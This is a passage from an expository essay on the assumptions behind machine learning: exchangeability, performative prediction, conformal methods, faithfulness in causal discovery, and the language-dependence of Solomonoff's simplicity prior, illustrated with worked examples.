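Spammers send mail in campaigns of nearly identical messages. Suppose a test set of 1,000 emails contains 20 from each of 50 campaigns, and the filter gets each campaign either entirely right or entirely wrong. The engineer then has only 50 independent results, so Hoeffding's margin is 19 points instead of 4.3. Collecting more emails from the same campaigns would not narrow the margin.

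This kind of failure is easy to miss because the measured error rate can still be right on average, even though the confidence placed in it is wrong. Scans from a single ward and thousands of ratings from a handful of people have the same problem.

### Predictions that change the outcome

A system's own output can also change the data. Researchers call this *performative prediction*, and *Machine Learning as Performative Materialist Practice* (2026) credits Perdomo and colleagues with formalising it in 2020. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) gives the example of a model that predicts pupils' success partly from the number of books at home. Families who find out can buy more books, and the number of books then no longer indicates what it did before.

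The formal version starts from a *distribution map*, D(θ), which gives the distribution of data that results from deploying a model with parameters θ. The model's *performative risk* is its average error on that data (*When Predictions Shape Reality*, 2026). In ordinary learning theory, D(θ) is the same for every θ. A model is *performatively stable* if it best fits the data its own deployment produces, so that retraining on that data leaves it unchanged.

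A hypothetical app forecasts what share of drivers will take a bridge. Without a forecast, 80% take it, and for every ten percentage points in the forecast, six more drivers in a hundred choose another route. The first model, trained on data from before the app, forecasts 80%, so only 32% take the bridge. After retraining on that result, the app forecasts 32%, and 61% take it. Further rounds give about 44%, 54% and 48%, and the forecasts settle at 50%, which matches the share of drivers who then take the bridge. If every ten points diverted twelve drivers in a hundred, the swings would grow and retraining would never reach the stable forecast.

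Retraining a medical prediction program can go wrong in two ways. If doctors treat a patient because the program predicts disease, the treatment may prevent the disease, and the next version learns that such patients are safe. If doctors rely too heavily on the program and record what it predicted, its errors enter the data as facts. *Actions Have Consequences* (2026) cites earlier findings that naive updating can make models worse in these settings, and that over-reliance raises the rate of false positives when a model later trains on cases it has already made predictions about.

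In *Performative Learning Theory*, Rodemann, Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues (2026) prove bounds on how well a model generalises when its predictions affect the people in the sample, the wider population, or both. In their worst case, the predictions make themselves true in the sample but false in the population, so the model looks right on the data its developers can check. They also find a trade-off between how much a model changes the world and how much it can learn from it.

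Developers do not always want to avoid these effects. *When Predictions Shape Reality* notes that firms with enough influence can use predictions to steer people towards more profitable behaviour. Ratti raises the related ethical concern that systems which assume people will behave as before can erode those people's agency.

### Is the assumption reasonable, and is it circular?

Doubts about the assumption date back to the beginnings of the mathematics. In 1703 Jacob Bernoulli, who proved the first law of large numbers, wrote to Leibniz about estimating chances from past cases. If younger people had outlived older ones 1,000 times and died before them 500 times, Bernoulli thought it safe to call the first outcome twice as probable. Leibniz replied that "new diseases attack mankind", and that no number of past deaths limits what may happen next.

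The statistician Glenn Shafer retells this exchange in Abstracta's *Special Issue III* (2009) and asks whether i.i.d. or exchangeability is really reasonable in many applications. He observes that the data sets researchers use to compare learning methods generally fail tests of exchangeability, and that researchers routinely shuffle them before making the comparison. Shuffling makes a data set exchangeable, but it also means that a filter is tested on emails from the same months as its training data, so the test would not detect the kind of drop that Holzinger and Colletti found.

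Harman and Kulkarni (*Response to Shafer, Thagard, Strevens, and Hanson*, 2009) reply that the assumption fits some real tasks, such as reading handwritten postal codes. They add that the theory works well enough when conditions change slowly, and that much of it extends to cases whose dependence on one another fades over time. They never meant the theory as a complete account of induction. This seems a fair defence of the theory, but developers still have to find out whether the assumption fits their own task.

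A newer objection is that the assumption is circular. Kim and Kang (2026), in *Machine Learning Beyond Statistical Consistency for Hybrid AI*, raise it against PAC ("probably approximately correct") learning, a family of guarantees that a learner will probably come close to the best rule available. They consider a machine that tries to learn a true probability, such as tomorrow's chance of rain. The record shows only whether it rained, and a wet day is compatible with a chance of 30% or 90%. To count how often its forecasts are wrong, the machine would need to know the true chance on each day, which is what it is trying to learn. The i.i.d. assumption gets around this by stipulating that the chance is the same every day. Kim and Kang conclude that the derivation of the guarantee already assumes something about the probability the machine is trying to learn. They also object that the guarantee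 follows from the assumption whatever the record contains, though they accept that PAC learning is very useful in practice.

The usual reply is that learning theory makes only conditional claims: if the cases are i.i.d., the error rate will probably be within the margin. *Philosophy and the practice of Bayesian statistics* (2010) describes statistical inferences as inductions "deductively guaranteed by the probabilistic assumptions" of a model. *Statistical learning theory and Occam's razor* treats i.i.d. as a kind of uniformity-of-nature assumption and says that the problem of induction remains.

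The word "circular" seems too strong, and it would be more accurate to call the premise undefended. Someone who assumes that the chance of rain is constant must still use past records to estimate whether it is 10% or 90%. The width of Hoeffding's margin does not depend on what was observed, but the estimate at its centre does. Kim and Kang's own example of successful learning also shows how much their standard rules out. In it, the machine learns the probability of a sentence within a finite body of text that it has in full, which it can do by counting. They acknowledge that their result does not cover sentences that never occurred in the text, which are the cases that require induction.

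The theory can be correct even if real data are not independent and identically distributed, because its guarantees apply only when they are. But a hospital that uses the program has to act as if its data meet that condition. Some guarantees don't require it, such as the regret bounds behind meta-induction. *Learning Whenever Learning is Possible* (2017) assumes only that learning is possible.

### What a test of exchangeability can detect

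Developers can check past data for signs that exchangeability has failed. One method, the *conformal test martingale*, scores how strange each new case looks and computes a *p-value*, the share of cases so far, including the new one, that are at least as strange. If the data are exchangeable and ties are broken at random, the p-values are spread evenly between 0 and 1. The method then tracks an imaginary gambler who starts with a stake of 1 and bets against this even spread. One possible bet multiplies the stake by 1/(2√p), so a p-value of 0.25 leaves the stake unchanged, 1 halves it, and 0.01 multiplies it by five.

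This bet is fair if the data are exchangeable, because the multiplier then averages exactly 1. An inequality that Jean Ville published in 1939 then limits the chance that the stake ever reaches 20 to at most one in 20, however long the betting goes on. A monitor that sounds an alarm when the stake reaches 20 therefore has at most a 5% chance of ever giving a false alarm. *Betting on Moments* (2026) explains that the gambler has to work from the p-values alone because no such bet can make money if it has to be fair given the full data.

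In the courier example, if late deliveries count as strange, a bet started on the day the warehouse closed would typically reach 20 within about five deliveries. A bet started 1,000 deliveries earlier would have lost nearly all its value by that day, because this bet tends to shrink while nothing changes. Monitors can restart the bet from time to time, but the lifetime guarantee then no longer applies as stated.

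No test detects every violation. Ramdas and colleagues give the example of a sequence in which the first coin has one bias and all later coins share another. This sequence isn't exchangeable, but a single toss of the first coin can never reveal this reliably. Tests also can't distinguish i.i.d. data from data that are merely exchangeable. In the two-coin example, an observer sees the tosses of only one coin, and these look i.i.d.

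Passing a test also cannot show that the source of the data will stay the same. As with Goodman's emeralds, the data recorded so far can fit a source that will change tomorrow exactly as well as one that will not.

A change in the inputs can set off an alarm without making a model perform worse. *Label-Free Performance Monitoring of Wireless Foundation Models* (2026) compared ways of monitoring a model for wireless signals. A detector that looked for changes in the inputs flagged 43% of the time windows from one harmless set of conditions, but only 13% from another set in which the model's estimates had become much worse. Estimating the model's error directly was more reliable.

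Han, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Premise Is the Problem*, show how dependence between cases can set off such a monitor. They studied models that forecast 96 time steps ahead and issue a new forecast at every step, so the outcomes for successive forecasts share 95 of their 96 values. In 60 simulated runs with no harmful change, the alarm went off in two or three when the forecasts had separate outcomes, and in 58 or 59 when the outcomes overlapped. The overlapping scores were in fact not exchangeable, but an operator would have read the alarm as a sign of trouble. Han and colleagues also found that a model that keeps updating can adapt to a lasting change so quickly that its own errors no longer reveal it. The errors of the original, frozen model gave a clearer signal.

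### Conformal prediction with and without exchangeable data

The same ranking idea can give almost any predictor a margin of error. In *conformal prediction*, a courier company that forecasts delivery times collects its errors on 99 past deliveries and sorts them by size. If the 90th smallest is 12 minutes, it reports each new forecast as plus or minus 12 minutes. When the old deliveries and the new one are exchangeable, the new error is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the ranking, so it has at least a 90% chance of being among the smallest 90. This guarantee holds even if the forecasting model is badly wrong, although the interval will then be wide. But the 90% is an average over all deliveries, and rural ones could fall outside the interval far more often.

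Han and colleagues mention several lines of work that relax the exchangeability requirement. Rina Foygel Barber and colleagues showed in 2023 that coverage declines gradually as data depart from exchangeability. If the company gives recent deliveries more weight, its coverage falls short of 90% by at most a weighted sum of how much each past delivery's distribution differs from the new one's. To use this bound, the company needs a limit on those differences, and it can't get one for tomorrow's delivery from past data.

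In 2021, Isaac Gibbs and Emmanuel Candès instead proposed adjusting the interval after every outcome. The company keeps a working miss rate, starting at 10%, and sets each interval to match it. With a typical step size, every miss lowers the working rate by 0.9 points, which widens the next interval, and every hit raises it by 0.1 points, which narrows it. These adjustments balance only if one interval in ten misses. The long-run miss rate therefore approaches 10% for any sequence of deliveries, even one an adversary chose. After 10,000 deliveries, it is within about one point of 10%.

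This guarantee needs no assumption about the source, but it covers only the average. The method could miss every delivery for a week after a warehouse closes and make up for it later with intervals too wide to be useful. It also can't adjust until the outcome of each delivery is available. If a hospital waits a year for a confirmed diagnosis and replaces its scanner in the meantime, it would be correcting its intervals with data from the old scanner.

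## Faithfulness: reading missing correlations as missing causes

Suppose the hospital's scanner never changes and its cases are i.i.d. With enough cases, a learner can measure how any two quantities vary together as precisely as needed, but it still can't determine what would happen if someone changed one of those quantities. Patients who take a certain drug may recover more often because the drug works, or because doctors tend to give it to healthier people, and the record of who took it and who recovered fits both explanations.

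*Causal discovery* means working out causes from such records without running an experiment. Its output is usually a *causal graph*, a diagram whose arrows run from direct causes to their effects. Many methods rely on *conditional independence* to draw the arrows. For example, umbrella sales and road accidents both go up when it rains, so they are correlated over the year. But among only rainy days, or only dry ones, umbrella sales may carry no information about accidents. The two are then conditionally independent given the weather.

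Two assumptions connect statistical independence with the arrows in a causal graph. The *causal Markov condition* holds that each variable, given its direct causes, is independent of everything it does not affect. *Faithfulness* is the converse assumption that the data contain no independences except those the Markov condition implies for the graph. Kennaway (2013), in *When causation does not imply correlation*, sums up the Markov condition as "no correlation without causation" and faithfulness as "no causation without correlation".

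The Markov condition is less controversial than faithfulness. Kugler, Henckel and Weichwald (2026) point out in *Causal discovery needs explicit epistemic standards* that it holds by construction once we accept that a causal graph over the chosen variables, with no common cause left out, describes the system. Faithfulness does not hold by construction, because the effects of causes in a real system can cancel out.

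### How the PC algorithm draws arrows

The PC algorithm, which Peter Spirtes and Clark Glymour published in 1991, relies on both assumptions. It has four steps.

1. Connect every pair of variables with a line.
2. Test each pair for independence, first on their own, then given one other variable, then given two, and so on. Delete the line as soon as a test finds independence.
3. Find each trio in which A and C both have a line to B but not to each other. If A and C were independent without holding B fixed, draw both arrows into B.
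4. Add a direction to any other line if the opposite direction would create a loop or contradict step 3. Leave the rest without one.

Step 2 relies on faithfulness because it treats a missing correlation as a missing direct cause. Step 3 works because two independent causes of the same effect can become correlated when we hold that effect fixed. For example, a flat battery and an empty tank are independent faults, but among cars that won't start, finding petrol in the tank makes a flat battery more likely.

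If the data are faithful and plentiful, PC finds the true graph except for the directions of some arrows. It can't distinguish between *Markov equivalent* graphs, which imply the same independences, such as A → B → C and A ← B ← C.

### When two effects cancel out

Suppose X is how much people exercise, Z how much they eat and Y how much weight they gain. Exercise makes people hungrier, but it also burns energy. In suitable units,

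Z = 0.5X + noise

Y = 0.8Z − 0.4X + noise

An extra unit of exercise raises eating by 0.5, which adds 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4 to weight gain. Exercise also directly reduces weight gain by 0.4. The two effects cancel, so exercise and weight gain are uncorrelated.

PC deletes the line between exercise and weight gain but keeps the other two, because exercise correlates with eating and eating with weight gain. Since exercise and weight gain were independent without holding eating fixed, step 3 points both arrows into eating: X → Z ← Y. According to this graph, gaining weight makes people eat more and eating has no effect on weight, but in fact each unit change in eating changes weight gain by 0.8.

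More data would not help. If exercise and both noise terms follow bell curves with a variance of 1, the wrong graph reproduces every correlation exactly, with weight gain having a spurious effect of about 0.49 on eating. The right and wrong graphs are *observationally equivalent*, meaning that they predict the same observations.

*A Weaker Faithfulness Assumption based on Triple Interactions* (Marx, Gretton and Mooij, 2021) retells a medical case that Germund Hesslow described in 1976. Birth control pills can raise the risk of thrombosis directly, but they also lower it by preventing pregnancy, which itself raises the risk. If the two effects were equally large, taking the pill would be uncorrelated with thrombosis.

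Uhler, Raskutti and colleagues (2013) note in *Geometry of the faithfulness assumption in causal inference* that the problem disappears if the researcher already knows the order in which the variables influence one another. A researcher who knows that exercise comes first and weight gain last can predict weight gain from exercise and eating together, and will find the coefficients −0.4 and 0.8.

### How unlikely is an exact cancellation?

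In the example, the correlation between exercise and weight gain disappears only if the direct effect of exercise is exactly −0.4. At −0.39 or −0.41, the two would be correlated, and with enough data PC would keep the line between them. If the coefficients come from any smooth probability distribution, the chance of exact cancellation is zero. This is the main defence of faithfulness. Spirtes, Glymour and Richard Scheines in 1993, and Christopher Meek in 1995, expressed this mathematically by showing that unfaithful systems have *measure zero*, just as a line drawn on a sheet of paper has no area.

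However, the smooth distribution is a prior, and it makes absent effects as improbable as exact cancellations. If exercise had no direct effect on weight, its coefficient would be exactly zero, and a smooth prior gives that value probability zero. By the same reasoning, we could assume that every variable directly affects every later one, and causal discovery would have no missing arrows to find. Defenders of faithfulness need a reason to treat exact zeros as common and exact cancellations as rare.

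Judea Pearl justifies reading a missing correlation as a missing cause by arguing that causal mechanisms are autonomous, so each can change while the others stay the same. A correlation that is missing because there is no mechanism would stay missing through such changes, but one that is missing because two mechanisms cancel out would appear. Soares, Koukorinis and colleagues (2026) point out in *Causal Discovery Grounding and the Naturalness Assumption* that Pearl introduced this argument with "I believe" in the 2000 edition of his textbook and with "of course" in the next. They find it less convincing for real data, where it is often unclear what changing one variable on its own would mean.

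Lin and Zhang (2018), in *How to Tackle an Extremely Hard Learning Problem*, generalize the objection. Infinitely many assumptions fail only on a set of measure zero, so the measure-zero argument gives no reason to choose faithfulness over the others. Kugler and colleagues offer a usable rival, *covariance-faithfulness*, which requires the graph to account for every missing linear correlation, whereas faithfulness requires it to account for every independence. Neither assumption implies the other. The measure-zero argument was originally about linear systems with bell-curve noise, where the two assumptions coincide, so it supports both equally. Kugler and colleagues attribute the field's preference for faithfulness to convention alone.

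### Near-cancellations in finite data

Suppose the direct effect of exercise is −0.39, which makes the system faithful. The correlation between exercise and weight gain is then about 0.008. With 1,000 people, a standard test would miss it about 94% of the time, and PC would usually draw the same wrong graph as before. Detecting it 80% of the time would take roughly 130,000 people. If the direct effect were −0.399, it would take about 13 million.

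PC is therefore *pointwise consistent* but not *uniformly consistent*. For any faithful system, PC's chance of error shrinks to zero as data accumulate, but no single sample size keeps that chance low for all faithful systems. In 2003 James Robins and colleagues proved that no method can be uniformly consistent under the Markov condition and faithfulness alone. This holds even without hidden common causes, as long as the causal order is unknown.

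In *Strong Faithfulness and Uniform Consistency in Causal Inference*, Zhang (2012) shows that a stronger assumption, *strong faithfulness*, restores the uniform guarantee. It requires every correlation that the graph does not rule out to exceed some threshold λ. But the set of systems that violate this assumption does not have measure zero, so the main defence of faithfulness no longer applies.

Uhler and colleagues studied what share of possible systems have a nonzero correlation smaller in size than the threshold λ, with coefficients drawn uniformly between −1 and 1. Three variables give six correlations to check: three between pairs, and three more with the remaining variable held fixed. A rough calculation suggests that about 6 percent of systems with three fully connected variables fail when λ is 0.01. Ten variables have 45 pairs, and each pair has 256 possible sets of other variables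 to hold fixed, which makes 11,520 correlations. A sparse graph rules many of these out. Even so, Uhler and colleagues found that the share of failures can be "surprisingly large" for ten variables with an average of two neighbours each and a λ of 0.01. With 40,000 cases, a standard test would detect a correlation of 0.01 only about half the time.

The measure-zero argument also depends on coefficients having some smooth distribution. A defender could object that real coefficients are not spread evenly between −1 and 1, but it would be odd to accept a smooth distribution for exact cancellations and reject it for near ones.

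*How long must an honest confidence interval be after causal discovery* (Zhao, 2026) shows that, in linear systems, the damage depends on which link is weak. Suppose a hospital wants to estimate a drug's effect on recovery, but doesn't know whether patients' blood pressure is a reason for taking the drug or a result of taking it. The drug's price could help determine which, if it directly affects only who takes the drug. Price and blood pressure will be correlated if the drug changes blood pressure, but not if blood pressure only influences who takes the drug.

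If patients hardly react to the price, the data can't distinguish these two graphs, which may give quite different effects on recovery. A single interval that accounts for this uncertainty has to stretch from one effect to the other, and adding patients won't shrink it. Zhao calls such a weak link *malignant*. A weak link between the drug and blood pressure is *benign*, because the two graphs then give nearly the same effect. The interval in the malignant case is long because it has to be one unbroken range, and Zhao shows that the hospital could instead report a separate short interval for each graph with little loss.

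### Thermostats and other systems that cancel by design

All these probabilities treat the coefficients as random. Kennaway objects that many systems exist to make effects cancel. A *control system* holds some quantity near a target by opposing disturbances, as a thermostat does with room temperature and the body does with its own temperature.

In an idealised house, the room temperature is the outside temperature plus whatever the heating adds, apart from small effects from sun and draughts. The thermostat is set to 20°C, and the heating makes up the difference exactly.

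| Day | Outside (°C) | Heating adds | Sun and draughts | Room (°C) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 20 | −0.1 | 19.9 |
| 2 | 5 | 15 | +0.1 | 20.1 |
| 3 | 10 | 10 | +0.1 | 20.1 |
| 4 | 15 | 5 | −0.1 | 19.9 |

The heating has a correlation of −1 with the outside temperature, and the room temperature has a correlation of exactly zero with both. If these figures came from a long record, PC would link the heating to the outside temperature and leave the room temperature unconnected. A homeowner who trusted that graph might turn off the heating on the first day to save fuel, expecting the room to stay near 20°C, but it would fall to about freezing.

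Real thermostats sense only the temperature near them, and the pattern still appears. Kennaway simulated a controller that raises its output while the controlled quantity is below target and lowers it while the quantity is above. Over a million time steps, the output had a correlation of 0.002 with the controlled quantity and −0.999 with the outside disturbance, although the disturbance reached the controller only through that quantity. Changing the controller's settings or collecting more data would not restore the missing correlations.

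A heating system controlled by a thermostat can also mislead people in other ways. A candle next to the thermostat makes the rest of the room colder, because it warms the thermostat, which then turns the furnace down. Kennaway remarks that someone who had found the furnace but not the thermostat might look for a device that detects candles.

PC assumes that causes never run in a loop, but with a thermostat, the room and the heating affect each other. That violation, rather than unfaithfulness, could explain the failure. However, Kennaway found that several methods that allow loops or change over time each relied on some condition that control systems violate. He adds that the data from his examples are faithful to some causal graph, but never to the true one, so a check for unfaithful data would not catch the mistake.

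Kennaway's evidence is theoretical, and he left open how much these effects distort analyses of real data. Work in biology suggests that they do. *Cyclic Causal Discovery from Continuous Equilibrium Data* (2013) reports several apparent violations of faithfulness in measurements of proteins that carry signals inside cells. One is between Mek and Erk, although biologists agree that Mek causes Erk. Mazaheri, Zhang and Uhler (2026), in *Relaxing Faithfulness with Intervention-Only Causal Discovery*, point to genes that compensate for one another, and consider cancellations "*very likely* in practice".

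Kennaway writes that control systems are everywhere in the life and social sciences. He argues that if a psychological or social system contains one that researchers don't know about, correlations between the system's inputs and outputs will not reveal how it works. He does not discuss what people value, but people do keep many of the things they care about steady, and an invented case shows how his argument might apply to them.

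A woman with diabetes checks her blood sugar and injects insulin to match her meals. Because her doses offset the carbohydrates almost perfectly, her blood sugar barely moves and correlates with neither. A system that assumed faithfulness would conclude from her records that insulin has no effect on her blood sugar, and it might then treat the injections as unnecessary.

Kennaway describes a way to find such cases, the Test for the Controlled Variable, which he credits to William Powers. The researcher disturbs a quantity and checks whether it stays stable when it should change. If the woman drinks a glass of juice and her blood sugar hardly rises, something must be opposing the juice, and the extra insulin is an obvious candidate. The test requires an intervention, prior knowledge that juice raises blood sugar, and a disturbance small enough for her to handle.

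### Which violations leave a trace

Some failures of faithfulness can be detected from the data. Marx and colleagues give the example of two fair coins, X and Z, and a third variable, Y, that records whether they landed differently, with occasional errors. Neither coin alone predicts Y, so every pair of variables is independent and PC deletes all three lines, even though the two coins together predict Y. No causal graph is faithful to data with this pattern, so a researcher who tests for it can discover that faithfulness has failed.

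The exercise example leaves no such trace, because its data are faithful to the wrong graph. In 2008 Jiji Zhang and Peter Spirtes worked out how far faithfulness can be tested. If the true graph has a line between two variables exactly when the data show no independence between them, the data can show whether PC's rule for directions is safe. The assumption about lines can also be tested, as long as no effects cancel within a triangle of three directly linked variables. The researcher could have detected the cancellation if eating had affected weight gain only through some fourth measured variable.

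Lin and Zhang use a weaker condition from Pearl, called *minimality*, to separate the testable and untestable parts of faithfulness. A graph that satisfies the Markov condition is minimal if no other such graph implies all the same independences and at least one more. The true graph in the exercise example has all three arrows and implies no independences. It is not minimal, because X → Z ← Y also fits the data and implies that exercise and weight gain are independent. On their account, no observational data can test minimality, but everything faithfulness adds to it is testable.

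### What a method has to give up

Textbook causal discovery assumes faithfulness to guarantee that a method eventually reaches the truth. Without that assumption, two different graphs can produce the same data, so a method that is right about one will be wrong about the other. Lin and Zhang accept this limit, assume only the Markov condition and i.i.d. sampling, and look for the best guarantee still possible.

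They want a method that converges to the true graph, up to Markov equivalence, almost everywhere, meaning that every neighbourhood of systems contains a smaller one with no exceptions. They also want the method to be stable, meaning that wherever it converges, a large enough sample makes errors unlikely for all slightly different systems with the same graph. Finally, no other method should converge in all the same cases and some others. They prove that such a method exists when every variable has finitely many possible values. They also prove that any method that is stable and converges almost everywhere can find the truth only where the true graph is minimal, so it has to proceed as if minimality held.

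The exercise example shows why. Suppose a stable method converged to the true graph, with all three arrows. It would also converge to three arrows for every nearby three-arrow system, including those in which the effects still cancel exactly. But the systems with exact cancellation produce the same data as nearby systems whose true graph is X → Z ← Y. The method would therefore get a whole neighbourhood of two-arrow systems wrong, so it would not converge almost everywhere. A stable method that does converge almost everywhere must fail when the effects cancel exactly.

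This argument is better than the measure-zero one because it identifies a single assumption and shows what a method would lose without it. It also gives faithfulness a conditional defence. If a researcher has tested the data and found a graph that is faithful to them, then by the same reasoning the method must treat that graph as the true one, up to Markov equivalence.

Like Reichenbach's defence of induction, though, the theorem supports a policy without giving any reason to think it will succeed in a particular case. Lin and Zhang say explicitly that they are not describing the causal world. If effects do cancel in someone's data, the recommended method will settle on the wrong graph, and will do so more firmly as the data grow.

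### Experiments and weaker assumptions

When observation can't reveal a cancellation, a researcher can intervene instead. Mazaheri and colleagues propose learning causal graphs from *hard interventions*, which set a variable to a chosen level regardless of its usual causes. Biologists do this when they knock out a gene.

Their algorithm first changes each variable on its own and records what else changes. In the exercise example, changing exercise changes eating but not weight gain, and changing eating changes weight gain, so the algorithm treats both eating and weight gain as possible direct effects of exercise. It then holds eating fixed and changes exercise again. Weight gain now falls by 0.4 per unit of exercise because the opposing effect through eating is gone, and the algorithm correctly keeps all three arrows. In linear systems, the method requires only that each direct effect be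 large enough to detect.

Mazaheri and colleagues tested their method on 30 simulated graphs, each with ten variables and about 25 arrows. They counted errors as the number of arrows that had to be added, deleted or reversed to reach the true graph. With very strong interventions and no limit on how many variables it could fix at once, the method made about four errors. In simulations with cancelling effects, two conventional methods made roughly 15 to 19 errors, while the new one recovered most of the graph. The comparison was uneven, because only the new method could request further experiments, and it lost its advantage when interventions were weak.

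The method can require a researcher to fix nearly every variable at once, and Mazaheri and colleagues found no real data sets with interventions on that scale. It also assumes no hidden common causes and no loops. A gene that compensates for another along a separate path fits these conditions, but a thermostat does not. Researchers still have to rely on observation where experiments would be impossible or unethical.

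Another approach still uses observational data but weakens the assumption. Marx and colleagues would let a variable count as a cause even if it predicts the effect only in combination with another, as each coin does. *Operationalising Weaker Faithfulness* (Hourican and Quax, 2026) turns this idea into two working methods. The first changes both stages at which an algorithm deletes lines. On 20 simulated data sets containing the coin pattern, it found both causes every time, but it also added false lines. Changing only one stage never found both causes.

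Their second method returns every graph that fits the weaker assumption. This suits the coin pattern, where any of the three variables could be the common effect. But the number of possible graphs grows very quickly with the number of variables, and none of their 400 searches with twelve or twenty variables had finished when they stopped the study. A weaker assumption holds in more cases, but it rules out fewer graphs, so choosing among the remaining ones takes more data.

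### How much do violations matter in practice?

In *The Robustness of Differentiable Causal Discovery in Misspecified Scenarios*, Yi, He and colleagues (2025) simulated data that broke the assumptions of causal discovery algorithms and counted the resulting errors. They ran more than 70,000 experiments with twelve algorithms and eight kinds of violation, including unfaithful data. They classify only two of the twelve algorithms, PC and one other, as dependent on faithfulness. A newer family of algorithms, which searches for the graph by gradual numerical adjustment, performed well under most violations but did worse when the researchers rescaled all the variables to a similar spread.

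This exception suggests that some of the robustness comes from a different assumption. In many simulated data sets, each variable adds noise to what it receives from its causes, so variables further down the graph vary more. Kugler and colleagues cite earlier work showing that sorting variables by how much they vary can reveal much of the causal order, and that at least one algorithm in this newer family exploits this pattern. Rescaling the variables removes the pattern. An algorithm can therefore do without faithfulness on a benchmark by relying on a pattern that a user's own data may not contain.

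In *TCD-Arena*, Stein, Penzel and colleagues (2026) tested ten algorithms on data recorded over time, in about 30 million runs. They increased each of 33 assumption violations step by step to see how fast each method deteriorates, which is more useful than knowing only that it can fail. Three of the violations concern faithfulness. Two bring opposing effects closer to exact cancellation, and one shrinks all effects towards zero. The algorithms tolerated different violations, and combining several algorithms showed promise for improving overall robustness.

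Kugler and colleagues argue that such tests are not neutral either, because whoever designs a benchmark decides which systems count as typical. On random graphs with 50 variables, an algorithm called FLOP beat DirectLiNGAM, although the data met all of DirectLiNGAM's assumptions and FLOP is not designed to find every direction. This happened because random graphs leave few directions in doubt. On simple chains, where the directions are the hard part, DirectLiNGAM did better. Rescaling the data removes the clue from growing variation, but it also pushes the simulated systems closer to cancellation. Kugler and colleagues suspect that every benchmark favours some assumption. They want researchers to state which one, and to report when their methods fail as well as when they work.

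Soares and colleagues offer a way to use evidence to correct the assumption itself. Their *naturalness* principle replaces the rule that no association means no effect with a graded one, in which the strength of an observed association limits how strong the causal dependence can be. It is still unclear how tight that limit is. A hospital that has only observational records could estimate it from similar hospitals that have also run randomised trials, which show the true effects. If weak associations seldom hid strong effects there, the hospital has some reason to think they seldom do in its own records.

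So far the method addresses only whether hidden common causes distort the relation between a particular treatment and its outcome. It also needs an expert to decide which hospitals are similar enough to learn from. If the hospital's doctors adjust doses more closely than those at the trial hospitals did, cancellations could be more common in its records than one would expect from the trials.

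## Simplicity priors and the choice of language

In the exercise example, two causal graphs fit the same correlations, and the PC algorithm drew the one with fewer arrows. Scientists often make similar choices. If a straight line and a wavy curve both pass close to every point on a chart, most people trust the line. This preference for the simpler of two hypotheses that fit equally well is called Occam's razor. A *simplicity prior* builds the preference into a learner by giving more probability to hypotheses with shorter descriptions. To measure the length of a description, the designer first has to choose a language to write it in.

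### Kolmogorov complexity and Solomonoff's prior

The *Kolmogorov complexity* of an object is the length, in bits, of the shortest program that outputs it in a chosen programming language. A string of a million zeros has low complexity because a short loop prints it. A record of a million coin tosses almost always has a complexity close to a million bits or more, because there are far fewer short programs than possible records. Fewer than one such record in a thousand can be printed by a program more than ten bits shorter than the record itself.

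The American researcher Ray Solomonoff used this idea to construct a prior in 1964. Imagine a computer that reads its program from coin tosses, with heads for 1 and tails for 0. The chance that the tosses spell out one particular program of K bits is 2^(−K). Solomonoff's prior gives a data sequence x the probability that such a random program produces output beginning with x:

M(x) = Σ 2^(−ℓ(p))

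The sum runs over the programs p whose output begins with x, excluding any that only add unused bits to a shorter one. The length of p is ℓ(p). *Algorithmic Information Theory* explains that the formula keeps every explanation that fits the data but gives the short ones more weight. A hypothesis whose shortest program has K bits gets a weight of about 2^(−K).

Suppose a 20-bit program outputs "green" for every emerald, and a 50-bit program outputs "green" before 2100 and "blue" from then on. Their weights are 2^(−20) and 2^(−50), so the odds in favour of the first are 2^30, or about a billion to one. Both programs fit every emerald found so far, so the evidence leaves these odds unchanged, and the learner is nearly certain that emeralds found in 2100 will be green.

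That looks like an answer to Goodman, and some researchers have claimed more for the method. *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* describes the old problem of choosing prior probabilities as "solved by Solomonoff's universal prior".

### How a new language reverses the odds

The lengths of 20 and 50 bits are for programs written in one language, which we can call A. Suppose someone designs another language, B, in which the single bit 1 is a complete program that outputs "green" until 2100 and "blue" afterwards. Every other program in B consists of eleven zeros followed by a program in A. B can do everything that A can, but the shortest program for a given output has a different length.

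| Hypothesis | Length in A | Length in B |
|---|---|---|
| Always green | 20 bits | 31 bits |
| Green until 2100, then blue | 50 bits | 1 bit |
| **Odds** | **A billion to one for green** | **A billion to one for blue** |

Description length alone cannot justify the complaint that B is rigged, even though no programmer would reserve the shortest program for an odd hypothesis about emeralds. Muhlstein (2020), in *The Relativity of Induction*, notes that whichever language we start from will seem the simplest, because it needs no translator and all the others do. Neth (2022), in *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction*, draws the same conclusion about the emeralds. Without an independent reason to prefer a "natural" language to a "gruesome" one, Solomonoff's prior gives no reason to expect green.

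Defenders of the prior usually reply with the *invariance theorem*. It concerns universal languages, meaning those in which someone could write any possible computation. For any two of them, A and B, there is a constant c such that, for every object x,

|K_A(x) − K_B(x)| ≤ c

where K_A and K_B are the Kolmogorov complexities in each language. The theorem holds because a programmer can write a translator for A in B and put it in front of any program written in A, and can do the same in the other direction. The constant never has to exceed the length of the longer translator. In the example, going from A to B adds at most 11 bits and going from B to A adds at most 49, so c is 49.

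A difference of 49 bits hardly matters for a record of a billion bits, but c depends on the two languages and can be arbitrarily large. Sterkenburg (2026) explains in *Solomonoff Induction* that if we fix the two languages first, the difference per bit of data shrinks to zero as the data grow. But the difference can be "literally anything" if we choose the languages after fixing the data.

Every real learner has a finite record, so the theorem does not determine which language it should trust. Muhlstein proves that for any finite record, and any ordering of a finite set of hypotheses that fit it, some language ranks those hypotheses by simplicity in that order.

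### Agreement in the long run

The defenders' second reply is that learners using different languages will almost certainly come to agree as data accumulate. Neth accepts this for Solomonoff's own prior but points out that nobody can use that prior, because no algorithm can calculate it. To find the shortest program for a string, we would need to know whether shorter programs that are still running will ever output it, and there is no general way to tell. A real system would have to use an approximation, for example by ending the search after a fixed time.

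Approximations do not always come to agree. This follows from an argument that the philosopher Hilary Putnam published in 1963. For any prior that a computer can calculate, we can build a sequence by repeatedly adding whichever bit is less probable under the prior, or 0 if both are equally probable. The sequence follows an exact rule, but the prior never predicts it better than a coin toss would. The even weighting from the oatmeal example always gives fifty-fifty, so its sequence is an endless row of zeros.

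Every computable prior therefore gives zero probability to some computable pattern, and two approximations can rule out different patterns. Neth cites a result that learners that use them may then move towards complete disagreement even though they see the same data. Defenders must choose between guaranteed agreement and a method that someone could run.

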